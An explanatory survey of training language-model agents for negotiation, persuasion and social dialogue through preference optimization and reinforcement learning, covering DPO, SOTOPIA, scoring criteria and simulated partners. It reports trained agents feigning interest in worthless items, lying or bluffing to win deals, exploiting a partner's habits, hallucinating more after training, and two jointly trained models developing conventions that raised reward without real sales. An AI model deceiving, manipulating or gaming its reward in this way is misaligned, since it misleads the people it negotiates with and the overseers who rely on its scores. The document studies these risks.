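# Multi-turn preference optimization for social, persuasive and negotiation dialogue

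## Goal-driven dialogue and how preference training works

Multi-turn preference optimization trains a language model to reach a goal through conversation, such as negotiating a good price, persuading someone to donate to charity, or calming someone down. Trainers give the model pairs of dialogues or dialogue segments, one better than the other, and adjust it to make the better kind more likely. In most of this work, a second language model plays the other person, and a model also judges which dialogue was better. The technique developed from methods for training chatbots to give single answers that people like. Conversations are harder to train on because they span many replies and depend partly on what the other person does.

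### A phone for sale

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) includes a short negotiation over a new Samsung phone with an asking price of $650. The buyer, played by a person, has a private target of $454, and the seller has a private target of $610. Both are promised a bonus for beating their target and a penalty for missing it badly, and either can reject an offer or walk away. The seller starts by quoting the full price and praising the phone. The buyer answers that a shop charges about the same and gives a warranty, so the seller comes down to $620 and reveals that this is slightly above target. The buyer then offers $400, arguing that nobody can vouch for where the phone came from.

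When GPT-4 played a buyer with a target price of $454, it sometimes opened at exactly $454, so every later concession raised the price above its target. People tended to open lower and often closed below $454. An opening offer of $400 looks worse than $454 when judged alone, because the seller is less likely to accept it. But how good an opening bid is becomes clear only several turns later, and it depends on what the seller does in between.

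Social dialogue also has no set of correct replies to train against. In mathematics, a correct solution usually needs correct intermediate steps. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sotopia-RL* that this isn't true of social tasks, where a misleading claim can win a negotiation and a remark that doesn't advance the goal can keep the other person talking. The right reply also depends on the listener. Zhou and colleagues give the example of asking a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call. An appeal to good manners may work on someone who values conformity, while a more caring partner may respond better to hearing how the texting makes the speaker feel. Trainers can still compare two ways of continuing a conversation and judge which went better.

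### Copying, comparing and practising

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It assigns each possible reply a probability based on the conversation so far and the agent's private goal, and training changes those probabilities.

The simplest method is behavioral cloning, which trains the policy to copy an expert. A stronger model or a person holds the conversations, and trainers raise the probability that the policy gives to the expert's replies. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents role-play invented social situations, kept the dialogues in which an agent scored well on reaching its goal, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on them. With GPT-4 as the judge, the small model's average goal score rose from 5.07 to 7.27 out of 10. A second round, in which it copied its own best conversations, raised the score to 7.62, the same as GPT-4's.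 Both rounds were supervised training and used no losing examples.

Cloning can make an agent too agreeable. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate GPT-4-turbo's conversations. Its score rose from 7.24 to 7.81 when it talked to a copy of itself but fell from 7.70 to 7.53 when it talked to GPT-4o. They attribute the drop to the agent becoming easy to persuade.

A preference pair supplies the losing example by including two replies or stretches of dialogue from a comparable starting point, with one marked as better. In the phone sale, both might begin just after the seller asks for $620. The buyer accepts in one, and holds out and pays $450 in the other.

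Online reinforcement learning trains the policy on new conversations that its current version holds during training, rather than on a fixed dataset. A reward function scores these conversations, and each update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The policy can discover moves that are missing from existing data, but trainers have to run the conversation partner and the scorer throughout training.

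### The DPO loss for one reply

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method for learning from pairs that the multi-turn work adapts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from an older recipe with two stages. Trainers first fit a separate reward model to people's choices between answers. They then use reinforcement learning to maximise that reward, minus a penalty for straying from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start. DPO aims at the same target in one stage, by minimising this loss:

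$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)
$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $x$ is the context. In dialogue this means the scenario, the agent's character and goal, and everything either side has said so far.
- $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the better and the worse reply to that context (w for win, l for lose).
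- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to reply $y$ in context $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. Their ratio, $\rho(y)$, is above 1 for a reply that training has made more likely and below 1 for a reply that it has made less likely.
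- $\beta$ is a positive number, the weight on the penalty for straying in the original recipe.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The formula comes from rearranging the solution to the older recipe. For any reward $r(x,y)$, the best policy under that recipe gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues then assume, following the standard Bradley-Terry model of choice, that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The $\beta \log Z(x)$ term is the same for both replies, so it cancels. This requires both replies to answer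 the same context, and pairs that cover several turns need a separate argument.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1, the bracket equals 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes $0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14$ with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ma and colleagues use for their own loss. The loss then falls to about 0.63.

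Each update raises the probability of the better reply and lowers that of the worse one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy, measured against the reference model, still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so both probabilities can fall as long as the worse reply's falls faster. The lost probability goes to replies outside the pair. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which the better reply's probability rises slowly and then falls, while the worse reply's falls throughout. Accounts of the cause differ somewhat. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step on one pair behaves as the formula suggests, and the problem arises when training on many pairs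 with related replies, because the updates affect one another. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports the effect with a single training example and traces it to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two replies, though further examples can make it worse. If similarity is the cause, dialogue training looks vulnerable, since two bids from the same buyer at the same point in a negotiation tend to be similar.

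Computing the loss on only one reply also does little for the rest of the conversation. Ma and colleagues applied DPO to the first turn of longer stretches of dialogue and tracked the later turns during training. The gap between better and worse later turns hardly changed.

### SOTOPIA

The phone sale comes from SOTOPIA, the simulated environment in which researchers have trained and tested most general-purpose social agents. Each task has a scenario that both sides know, two characters, and a private goal for each character. The characters have occupations, personalities, values and secrets. How much they can see of each other's profiles depends on their relationship. Friends see everything except secrets, and strangers see nothing. The agents take turns to speak, make a gesture, perform a physical action, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns. A judge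 then scores each agent on seven dimensions. Most training targets goal completion, which is scored from 0 to 10.

Zhou and colleagues built 90 scenarios that range from cooperation to open conflict. GPT-4 drafted them, mostly from material in older datasets, and the researchers checked the drafts by hand and discarded a tenth of them. Each scenario is paired with five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 test tasks.

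Papers also report results on a harder subset, but they count it differently. Zhou and colleagues chose the 20 tasks on which GPT-4 had the most trouble. In conversations with people on those tasks, GPT-4 scored 4.85 for achieving its goal and the people scored 5.95. Later papers mostly refer to 14 hard scenarios out of the 90. *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025) counts 70 tasks out of 450, which are the same 14 scenarios with five pairs of characters each. Modest differences on this subset call for some caution because 14 scenarios is a small sample.

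The environment is considerably simplified. In most experiments, two parties with fixed goals have one short encounter and take turns speaking without interrupting.

### The usual pipeline

Most projects go through the same steps in the same order. The details below come from Ma and colleagues, whose version is typical.

1. Trainers collect scenarios that do not overlap with the test. Here there were 410, which GPT-4 had written for the earlier *SOTOPIA-π* project: 100 for behavioral cloning and 310 for preference training.
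2. The cloned agent talks to a simulated partner, in this case either a copy of itself or GPT-4o.
3. A model judge scores the finished conversations. Any conversation in which the agent scored below 7 for its goal became a candidate for the losing side of a pair.
4. Trainers build the pairs. GPT-4o picked out the turn where the agent had gone wrong, and the agent replayed the conversation from that point five times. The best replay became the winner if it beat the original. The result was 1,019 pairs.
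5. The agent trains on the pairs with DPO or a relative of it, starting from the cloned model.
6. The finished agent takes the test on SOTOPIA's 90 scenarios, facing itself, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Against GPT-4o, the cloned agent scored 7.53 for its goal. DPO on single replies raised this to 7.80, and the version that compares several consecutive turns reached 8.13. However, GPT-4o was the partner and judge in both training and testing, and it also chose which turns to compare. The gain therefore mainly shows that the agent learned to do well with GPT-4o, as scored by GPT-4o. Against GPT-4o-mini, the score rose from 7.18 to 7.53, but this is only slightly broader evidence because GPT-4o was still the judge.

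### From hand-written rules to preference pairs

Early negotiation programs followed hand-written rules or relied on people to label the state of each dialogue. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained negotiators without those labels. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls, each with private values for the items, and trained small recurrent neural networks to imitate them. The imitators wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so the researchers trained them further with online reinforcement learning. They kept the partner, another imitator, frozen because the language drifted away from human English when both sides learned at once. Against the imitator, the trained negotiator scored 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.3, slightly below the imitator's 4.7, because fewer of its negotiations ended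 in a deal (67% against 77%). It also learned to feign interest in a worthless item so that it could later give it up as a concession.

Work on persuasion began by describing how people persuade each other. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 dialogues in which one person asked another to donate to a charity. They trained a classifier to recognise ten persuasion strategies, but did not train a model to persuade.

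Large language models could bargain without special training. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) had two of them haggle over a balloon, with the seller opening at $20 and the buyer at $10. A third model advised one side between rounds. This advice went into the prompt, and the models' weights did not change. In one sample run, the seller's price rose from $16 to $17. Stronger models kept improving over several rounds, but deals fell through more often as they pushed harder.

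From 2024, researchers updated the model's weights, first through behavior cloning in *SOTOPIA-π*, then with preference pairs in *SDPO*, and then with online reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues reward each utterance separately. *SAVOIR* (2026) divides credit for a conversation among its utterances using Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains on whole conversations and compares the main approaches on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are averages over four different partners on held-out tasks from *SOTOPIA-π*.

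| Training | Learns from | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3% |
| Behavioral cloning | Expert conversations | 47.4% |
| SDPO | Preference pairs of several turns | 43.9% |
| Sotopia-RL | Online practice, one reply at a time | 48.6% |
| SocialRL | Online practice, whole conversations | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.5, for reference | – | 69.0% |

Training on preference pairs did worse than plain behavior cloning here, whereas Ma and colleagues found that it did clearly better. The two studies used different base models, partners and test tasks, and each tested the rival methods as baselines for its own method, so it remains unclear which approach is better. The gap to GPT-5.5, a general-purpose commercial model, is harder to dismiss. The best small model trained with SocialRL, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, reached 59.6%, more than nine points lower.

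## Deciding what counts as a better conversation

Most work on social agents counts a conversation as better when a model judge scores the trained agent higher on progress toward its own goal. Other possible criteria include what both sides gain together and whether the agent told the truth. The choice of criterion determines which dialogue in a preference pair the policy learns to produce.

### One sale, three endings

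A seller will accept 200 or more for an item, and a buyer will pay up to 300. These limits are their reservation values, the worst prices they would accept rather than walk away. The gap of 100 is the surplus, which the price divides between them. Suppose the same opening leads to three dialogues. In A, the seller invents a rival buyer and closes at 290. In B, the seller says nothing false and closes at 250. In C, both sides are honest but fail to agree.

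| | A: 290, after a lie | B: 250, honestly | C: no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's gain | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Buyer's gain | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Seller's share of the surplus | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Joint surplus | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Product of the two gains | 900 | 2,500 | 0 |

A ranks first by the seller's share. A and B tie on joint surplus, because a sale at any price between 200 and 300 creates the same surplus of 100. B ranks first by the product of the gains, a standard measure in bargaining theory that peaks at an even split. C ranks last on all three measures. If the criterion is truthfulness, B and C tie and A ranks last, so a pair made of A and C would train the agent toward C instead of A.

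Scoring a negotiation by the seller's share ignores the buyer's outcome and how the seller got the deal. This is a serious omission in settings such as debt collection, where the interests of creditor and debtor diverge. Joint surplus ignores how the money is divided. It is more useful when the parties can trade across several issues, as when a tenant accepts a higher rent in return for a longer lease. The product of the two parties' gains captures fairness, but calculating it requires both reservation values. These are known in a simulation, but real negotiators usually hide them.

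The remaining criteria depend on more than the price. A relationship can stay good after a lie that nobody discovers. Truthfulness doesn't measure whether the conversation achieved anything. The buyer's later welfare may differ from what the transcript suggests. Suppose the seller had instead lied about the item's condition, and the item was worth only 260 to this buyer. Buying it at 290 would leave the buyer 30 worse off and cut the joint surplus to 60, but the transcript would still show a gain of 10 for the buyer.

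A last option is to ask whether the buyer, knowing all the facts, would endorse the outcome. This covers more than the other criteria but is the hardest to observe, because the transcript ends before the buyer has time to reflect. The answer can also be mixed, since the buyer in A might be glad to own the item but still object to how the seller got the price.

The way failed deals are scored can also change which bargaining style looks better. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents that people had designed by writing prompts. They measured the value each agent claimed, the total value created, the impression left on the other side and the number of turns. Warmer agents claimed less in negotiations that ended in a deal, but they reached deals more often, so they earned more overall when there were several issues to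 trade. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini without special training, so the result bears on how to score negotiations, not on how to train for them.

### SOTOPIA's seven dimensions

The most widely used set of criteria is the seven dimensions on which SOTOPIA's judge scores each agent.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
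| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it gained new and important information |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the encounter helped or hurt the relationship and the agent's standing |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Short-term and long-term economic gains |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept hidden what it wanted to hide |
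| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke social norms or laws |

Zhou and colleagues gave keeping secrets and following social rules only negative score ranges because they treat both as a baseline. Truthfulness has no dimension of its own. A judge can penalize a lie as a breach of social rules, but an agent also loses points for revealing something it meant to conceal.

Researchers often report an overall score, which *SOTOPIA-π* defines as the plain average of the seven scores. Because their ranges differ, the highest possible average is about 5.7. The worst breach of social rules lowers the total by 10 points, as much as learning nothing when the agent could have learned a great deal.

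*SOTOPIA-π* used goal completion alone for training, partly because GPT-4's ratings agreed best with people's on that dimension. When models played the characters, the correlation between GPT-4's and people's ratings was 0.71 for goals and 0.22 for secrets. Ma and colleagues used goal and relationship scores partly for a similar reason.

Later work with online reinforcement learning uses broader rewards. Yu and colleagues combine scores for goal, relationship and knowledge. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train one model to play every character, using the sum of all seven scores from a GPT-5 judge as the reward. They note that when two characters have opposing goals, one side's gain is the other's loss, so even perfect training could not keep raising both scores. The reward in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level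 Goal Rewarding* (2026) combines goal completion with measures of the predicted outcome, the completeness of the content and whether the agent followed its strategy. None of these rewards has a separate term for truthfulness.

Training on goals alone does not necessarily make other scores worse. On the hard tasks, human raters scored the best *SOTOPIA-π* model 1.91 points higher than the untrained model on relationship and 1.11 higher on social rules, but 0.14 lower on knowledge. However, the training was supervised and began by copying GPT-4, so the small model probably learned GPT-4's manners along with its tactics. Preference training or reinforcement learning could push a model further towards whatever raises the goal score.

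Ma and colleagues found that goal and relationship scores rose together after preference training, and they conclude that their agents were not getting results through threats or deception. This is plausible for threats, but the scores are weaker evidence against deception, because the buyer in dialogue A could still leave on excellent terms with the seller.

### Fitting a bargaining score to people's choices

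Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, used people's choices to decide how much each criterion should count. Their test environment, AgoraBench, has nine market settings, including monopolies and sales by instalment. The seller's opening price is always above the buyer's maximum, so the two have to bargain. Their score for the buyer, MERIT, is a weighted sum of three measures:

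$$
\text{MERIT} = \alpha\,\text{CS} + \beta\,\text{NP} + \gamma\,\text{AR}
$$

$$
\text{CS} = \frac{P_{\text{wtp}} - P_{\text{deal}}}{P_{\text{wtp}} - P_{\text{cost}}}, \qquad
\text{NP} = \frac{P_{\text{initial}} - P_{\text{deal}}}{P_{\text{initial}} - P_{\text{cost}}}, \qquad
\text{AR} = \frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{acquired}} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\text{desired}}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{acquired}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{desired}}\rVert}
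$$

- CS is consumer surplus, which the paper also calls agent utility. It is the buyer's share of the gap between the most they would pay, $P_{\text{wtp}}$, and the seller's cost, $P_{\text{cost}}$, when the sale closes at $P_{\text{deal}}$.
- NP is negotiation power, or how far the buyer moved the price down from the seller's opening offer, $P_{\text{initial}}$, towards the seller's cost.
- AR is the acquisition ratio, or how closely the product the buyer got matches the one they wanted. The vectors $\mathbf{v}$ are numerical representations of the two product descriptions, and AR is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 for the desired product. For a buyer who wanted a DSLR camera, a film camera scores 0.57.

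A negotiation that ends without a deal scores 0.

To set the weights, the researchers recruited 180 online workers, 20 for each of nine products. Each worker read 20 pairs of dialogues and chose the one in each pair that was more favourable to the buyer. In half of the pairs both buyers got the desired product, and in the other half the products differed. The researchers then fitted the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies DPO, to these choices, with MERIT in place of the reward. The weights, scaled to add up to 3, were 1.01 for consumer surplus, 0.88 for negotiation power and 1.10 for the acquisition ratio. With these weights, MERIT separated preferred from rejected dialogues better than profit alone, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 against 0.68, where 0.5 is chance.

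Suppose the seller in the worked example has a cost of 200 and opened at 350. If every sale includes the desired item, MERIT is 2.20 for B, 1.56 for A and 0 for C. A buyer who paid the full 300, and so gained nothing, would still score 1.40. The acquisition ratio contributes 1.10 of that, which the buyer gets for acquiring the desired item at any price. This seems too generous, because the most a buyer would pay should already reflect how much they want the item, so MERIT partly counts the same desire twice.

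One of the researchers' own comparisons shows the effect. A GPT-5.1 buyer that followed a fixed schedule of rising offers closed only 50% of its deals but earned $25.10 per attempt, counting failures as zero. The same model bargaining freely closed almost all of its deals but earned $22.50 per attempt. MERIT scored the free bargainer higher, at 1.85 to 1.42.

Human preference therefore entered MERIT in a limited way. The workers read other people's deals and judged them only from the buyer's side, so a successful bluff by the buyer counted in the dialogue's favour. Both sides were also allowed to deceive in these dialogues. Oh and colleagues report that allowing deception raised buyers' scores by 0.10 on average and deal rates by almost 11 percentage points, but much of that seems to come from including tasks with several products to choose from. For single products, judging by their figures,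 the score rose by about 0.07 and the deal rate barely changed. They warn that negotiators tuned under such rules could learn to lie.

After supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred dialogues, the score of gpt-oss-20b, an open model, rose from 0.99 to 1.46 on tasks with several products. It hardly changed on tasks with a single product.

### Turning several criteria into one label

A preference pair records which dialogue was better, but not by how much or in what respect. If A beats C because it ended in a sale, DPO raises the probability of all of A's replies relative to C's, including the lie, because the label doesn't show that the judge liked only the sale. Trainers can combine several criteria before they assign the label, and how they combine them affects which behaviors training reinforces.

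Ranking by priority compares conversations on the most important criterion first and uses the next one only to break ties. Ma and colleagues chose among replayed conversations this way, with goals ahead of relationships. Because the judge gives whole-number scores, ties are fairly common, so the choice sometimes depends on the relationship score. With truthfulness first and the seller's share second, the order in the example is B, C, A. But when both dialogues contain a lie, the one more profitable for the seller still ranks higher.

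A weighted sum lets a gain on one criterion make up for a loss on another. If the reward is the seller's share minus a penalty for lying, B beats A once the penalty exceeds 0.4, but C beats A only once it exceeds 0.9. With a penalty of 0.6, the agent would learn to prefer an honest sale to a dishonest one, but also to lie when it would otherwise lose the sale. A fixed penalty also matters less as the stakes rise. If the reward is measured in money instead, a penalty of 60 puts B ahead of A, by 50 to 30. If every price were ten times higher, the same penalty would leave A ahead, by 840 to 500.

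The weights can change during a conversation. In SocialRL, which uses online reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues score each reply on six dimensions they defined. Coherence, staying in character and building rapport count more in early replies, and advancing the goal counts more in the middle. Towards the end, the weights balance closing the deal against preserving the relationship. Scoring each reply gives the agent more guidance than a single final score, but a high score for goal progress can still offset low scores on other dimensions.

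A hard constraint removes any dialogue that breaks a rule from the possible winners, whatever else it achieved. Dialogue A could then never win, even against a dialogue with a worse lie. Of these methods, only the constraint ensures that the agent is never trained on a winning dialogue that contains a lie, provided the judge catches every lie. It also reduces the training data, because a conversation yields no usable pair when every replay of it breaks the rule.

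A rule against lying may also reduce performance. *AI-LieDar* (2024) tested language models in 60 scenarios in which telling the truth conflicted with achieving the goal. Changes in truthfulness affected success more when the goal was easy to quantify, as in selling something. The study tested prompted models, so it doesn't show how much performance a model trained to negotiate would lose. But sales and negotiation are probably where a rule against lying would conflict most with the rest of the reward.

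### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

A rule against manipulation might cover an agent that uses guilt or wears someone down, which a rule against false statements would not. But it would have to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, and philosophers disagree about where that line falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) sorts most theories into three groups.

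- Manipulation bypasses reason. One influential version defines it as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. This misses nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice. A broader version that covers all non-rational influence takes in too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking.
- Manipulation is trickery. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A false belief falls short, and so does guilt out of proportion to the facts. The invented rival buyer fits this account well, but nagging and emotional blackmail need not involve any trick.
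- Manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. An example is a doctor whose displeasure intimidates a patient into accepting a drug. Most defenders of this view claim only that some manipulation works this way.

An obvious response is to combine them. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulation works through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. A similar definition suits labelling dialogues: influence is manipulative when it works through deception, pressure or a person's vulnerabilities instead of reasons the person could endorse. By this test, an agent may adapt its argument to its listener. For example, it may tell someone who cares about good manners that texting during a call is rude, because that is a reason they accept, but it would be manipulative to make them afraid that their friends will drop them for it.

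The objection to combined definitions is that they don't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. Noggle more recently answered that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that no strict definition is possible. He thinks influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features of manipulation it has, and that much of it is harmless, such as calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier.

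Accounts of manipulation also disagree about whose standards count. Some require that manipulators themselves regard the reasons they offer as bad, while others require only that the reasons be bad. The first kind is difficult to apply to a language model, because it depends on what the model believes or intends. The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes a test that may suit trained agents better, in which influence is manipulative if the manipulator disregards whether the method reveals good reasons to the other person. Training that rewards only agreement seems likely to produce something close to this disregard, because the reward is the same whether the reasons were good or bad.

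Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. Many would accept manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and misdirection is part of many games. Haggling resembles a game in that each side expects the other to hide its limit. Inventing a rival buyer is harder to defend, because the real buyer may believe it. Manipulation can also be wrong when it helps its target, so measuring the other person's welfare is not enough to detect it.

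Trainers can label dialogues without first settling on a definition of manipulation. The applied ethicist Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. A judge could then record separately whether the agent made a false claim and whether it kept pressing after a clear refusal. People who define manipulation differently could still agree on most of the answers.

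## Choosing the simulated partner

A tactic earns a reward in training only if the simulated partner yields to it. Suppose a seller falsely tells a buyer that someone else is coming to see the item in an hour. The bluff becomes the preferred response in a preference pair if the simulated buyer believes it and pays more, and the rejected response if the buyer ignores it. Either way, the preference reflects how one model reacted, and people may react differently.

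Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, express the cost of this as a covariance:

$$
J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{deploy}} = \text{Cov}\big(R,\; 1-\bar{w}\big)
$$

Here $J_{\text{train}}$ is the agent's average reward with its training partner, $J_{\text{deploy}}$ is its average reward with the partners it meets later, and $R$ is the reward for one training conversation. The ratio $\bar{w}$ is the probability that later partners would give the replies in that conversation, divided by the probability that the training partner would. It is below 1 when the training partner is more likely to give those replies than later partners are.

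Suppose the bluff works 80% of the time on the training partner but 20% of the time on real buyers, and the reward is 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. Then $\bar{w}$ is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 when the buyer gives in and 0.8/0.2 = 4 when the buyer refuses. The covariance has magnitude 0.6, which equals the drop in average reward from 0.8 to 0.2. The formula holds only if the training partner has some chance of giving every reply that later partners might give. For example, if the training partner never walks out, the agent can't learn from it how to deal with people who do.

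### Fixed partners and copies of the policy

A fixed partner is a model whose weights don't change during training. It suits preference pairs because trainers can replay a conversation from the same point against the same partner, so a better outcome mostly reflects better replies. Using a fixed partner also takes less compute than training a second model. The drawback is that the agent can learn the partner's habits.

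Wang and colleagues measured this on the item-splitting task from *Deal or No Deal?* They trained Qwen-3.5-9B with online reinforcement learning against a frozen partner, which in one run was another Qwen-3.5-9B. The agent reached a deal in 89.7% of negotiations with that partner, 79.4% with GLM-5.2 and 59.6% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Training against a stronger partner largely removed this drop. An agent trained against DeepSeek V4 Pro closed 86.4% of deals with it and 88.4% with GLM-5.2, which it hadn't trained with. This agent closed 46.2% with a copy of itself, which the researchers take as a sign that it had learned to exploit DeepSeek. They may be right, but two copies of one negotiator can also fail for reasons that wouldn't arise with other partners, such as each waiting for the other to make the final proposal.

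The partner can also be a copy of the policy, which the SDPO researchers used for some of their training conversations. In the OMAR framework, Jiang and colleagues have one model play every character, so the partner changes with each update. This setup needs no second model to play the other side, works for groups as well as pairs, and gives the agent an opponent that improves as it does.

In 100 SOTOPIA conversations with its untrained version, the trained Qwen2.5-7B outscored a model trained with Sotopia-RL that talked to the same partner. The gap was wider on qualities that the reward had not included, especially willingness to compromise. However, GPT-5 judged the conversations in both training and testing, and the agent sometimes cooperated without giving anything up. In one example, a character asks for fried chicken tonight and promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow, but the conversation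 ends before the partner can find out whether the promise is kept.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest. The only goal was to win. When the trained model played the werewolves, their win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves that survived to the end had concealed their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those voted out. Werewolf's rules allow deception, so this isn't misbehavior, but it shows that practising against a copy of itself does not keep an agent honest when lying helps it win.

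Self-play at Werewolf also led the models to repeat the game's instructions and mix languages. One side always wins, so the winners' replies earned a reward even when they were nonsense. To keep training from failing, the researchers had to start from supervised training, withhold the reward from turns that GPT-5 judged to be poor, and stop early.

### Training the two sides separately

When one model plays both roles, an update that improves the seller also changes the buyer. IB-RL avoids this by training two models on the same conversations, each with its own reward and updates. In its main test, a salesperson phones a customer who has shown interest in a car, hoping to get permission to add them on WeChat, a messaging app. Both models began with supervised training, for which the researchers had about 50,000 real Chinese sales calls. DeepSeek V4 Pro then rewarded the salesperson mainly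 for the outcome and the customer for behaving realistically.

The customer's separate reward was essential. When both models shared one reward, they developed conventions that raised the reward without producing real sales, and the salesperson's success rate with an outside customer fell from 89.6% to 38.0%.

GPT-5.5 played the outside customer, taking three calls as each of 500 different people. The table shows how often a 9-billion-parameter salesperson succeeded in at least one of the three calls, how often it succeeded in all three, and how often it contradicted the information it had.

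| Training partner | At least one success | Three successes | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 62.8% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Frozen customer model | 78.8% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 19.6% | 9.9% |
| Three frozen models, chosen at random | 64.2% | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| Customer trained alongside (IB-RL) | 89.6% | 23.8% | 8.5% |

Joint training did best, but its lead over a single strong fixed partner was modest given the extra work. It was also unstable. In a run without safeguards, the salesperson's reward collapsed after about 25 rounds and its replies turned into repetitive templates. The researchers prevented this by sometimes bringing back older versions of each role and by updating the customer half as often. The poor result for three frozen partners was surprising, since variety should make it harder to exploit any one of them.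 The researchers suspect that lessons from the different partners interfered with one another.

Every form of reinforcement learning in the table raised the hallucination rate. IB-RL raised it from 10.3% to 28.6% for the smaller, 4-billion-parameter salesperson. Training with a partner that adapts makes the agent's tactics more general, but not necessarily honest.

### Personas and hidden preferences

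Another way to vary the partner is to give one model many characters to play. In *PB-GRPO*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 personas with 32 hidden preferences, so that four personas share each preference but differ in manner and situation. One is a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a more successful cousin. She wants someone to listen, and she withdraws if the agent offers advice. Claude Sonnet 4 plays the personas and scores, from 0 to 1, how well each conversation satisfied the hidden preference.

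The training method adapts GRPO, a form of online reinforcement learning that samples several conversations from the same starting point and rewards each one relative to their average. The adjusted reward for conversation $i$ from starting point $q$ is

$$
\hat{A}_{q,i} = \frac{r_{q,i} - \mu_q}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}
$$

where $r_{q,i}$ is its score, $\mu_q$ is the average score from that starting point, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ordinary GRPO divides by the spread of scores from one starting point, which is a noisy estimate when there are only a few conversations. PB-GRPO instead uses $\sigma_k$, the spread across all personas with the same hidden preference $k$. With 100 new personas, a trained Qwen2.5-7B scored above 0.70 in 63.8% of conversations, compared with 54.6% for ordinary GRPO.

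Hidden preferences are useful for social training because the agent has to find out what its listener wants, and one style can't please everyone. But the preferences in this study may not be very well hidden. The agent sees the persona, and the student's scenario mentions that she wants space to talk instead of a list of things to do better. The same model also plays the user and judges the conversation, and the study includes no check against people.

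Han, Du and colleagues (2026) did check their personas in *Ψ-Bench*, a test for persuaders rather than a training method. Its 690 cases cover debates from Reddit's Change My View forum, psychological counselling and everyday requests. DeepSeek-v3.2 plays clients whose profiles the persuader cannot see. Revealing the profiles raised persuasion scores by 18% on average across ten models, so these clients do respond to arguments that suit them.

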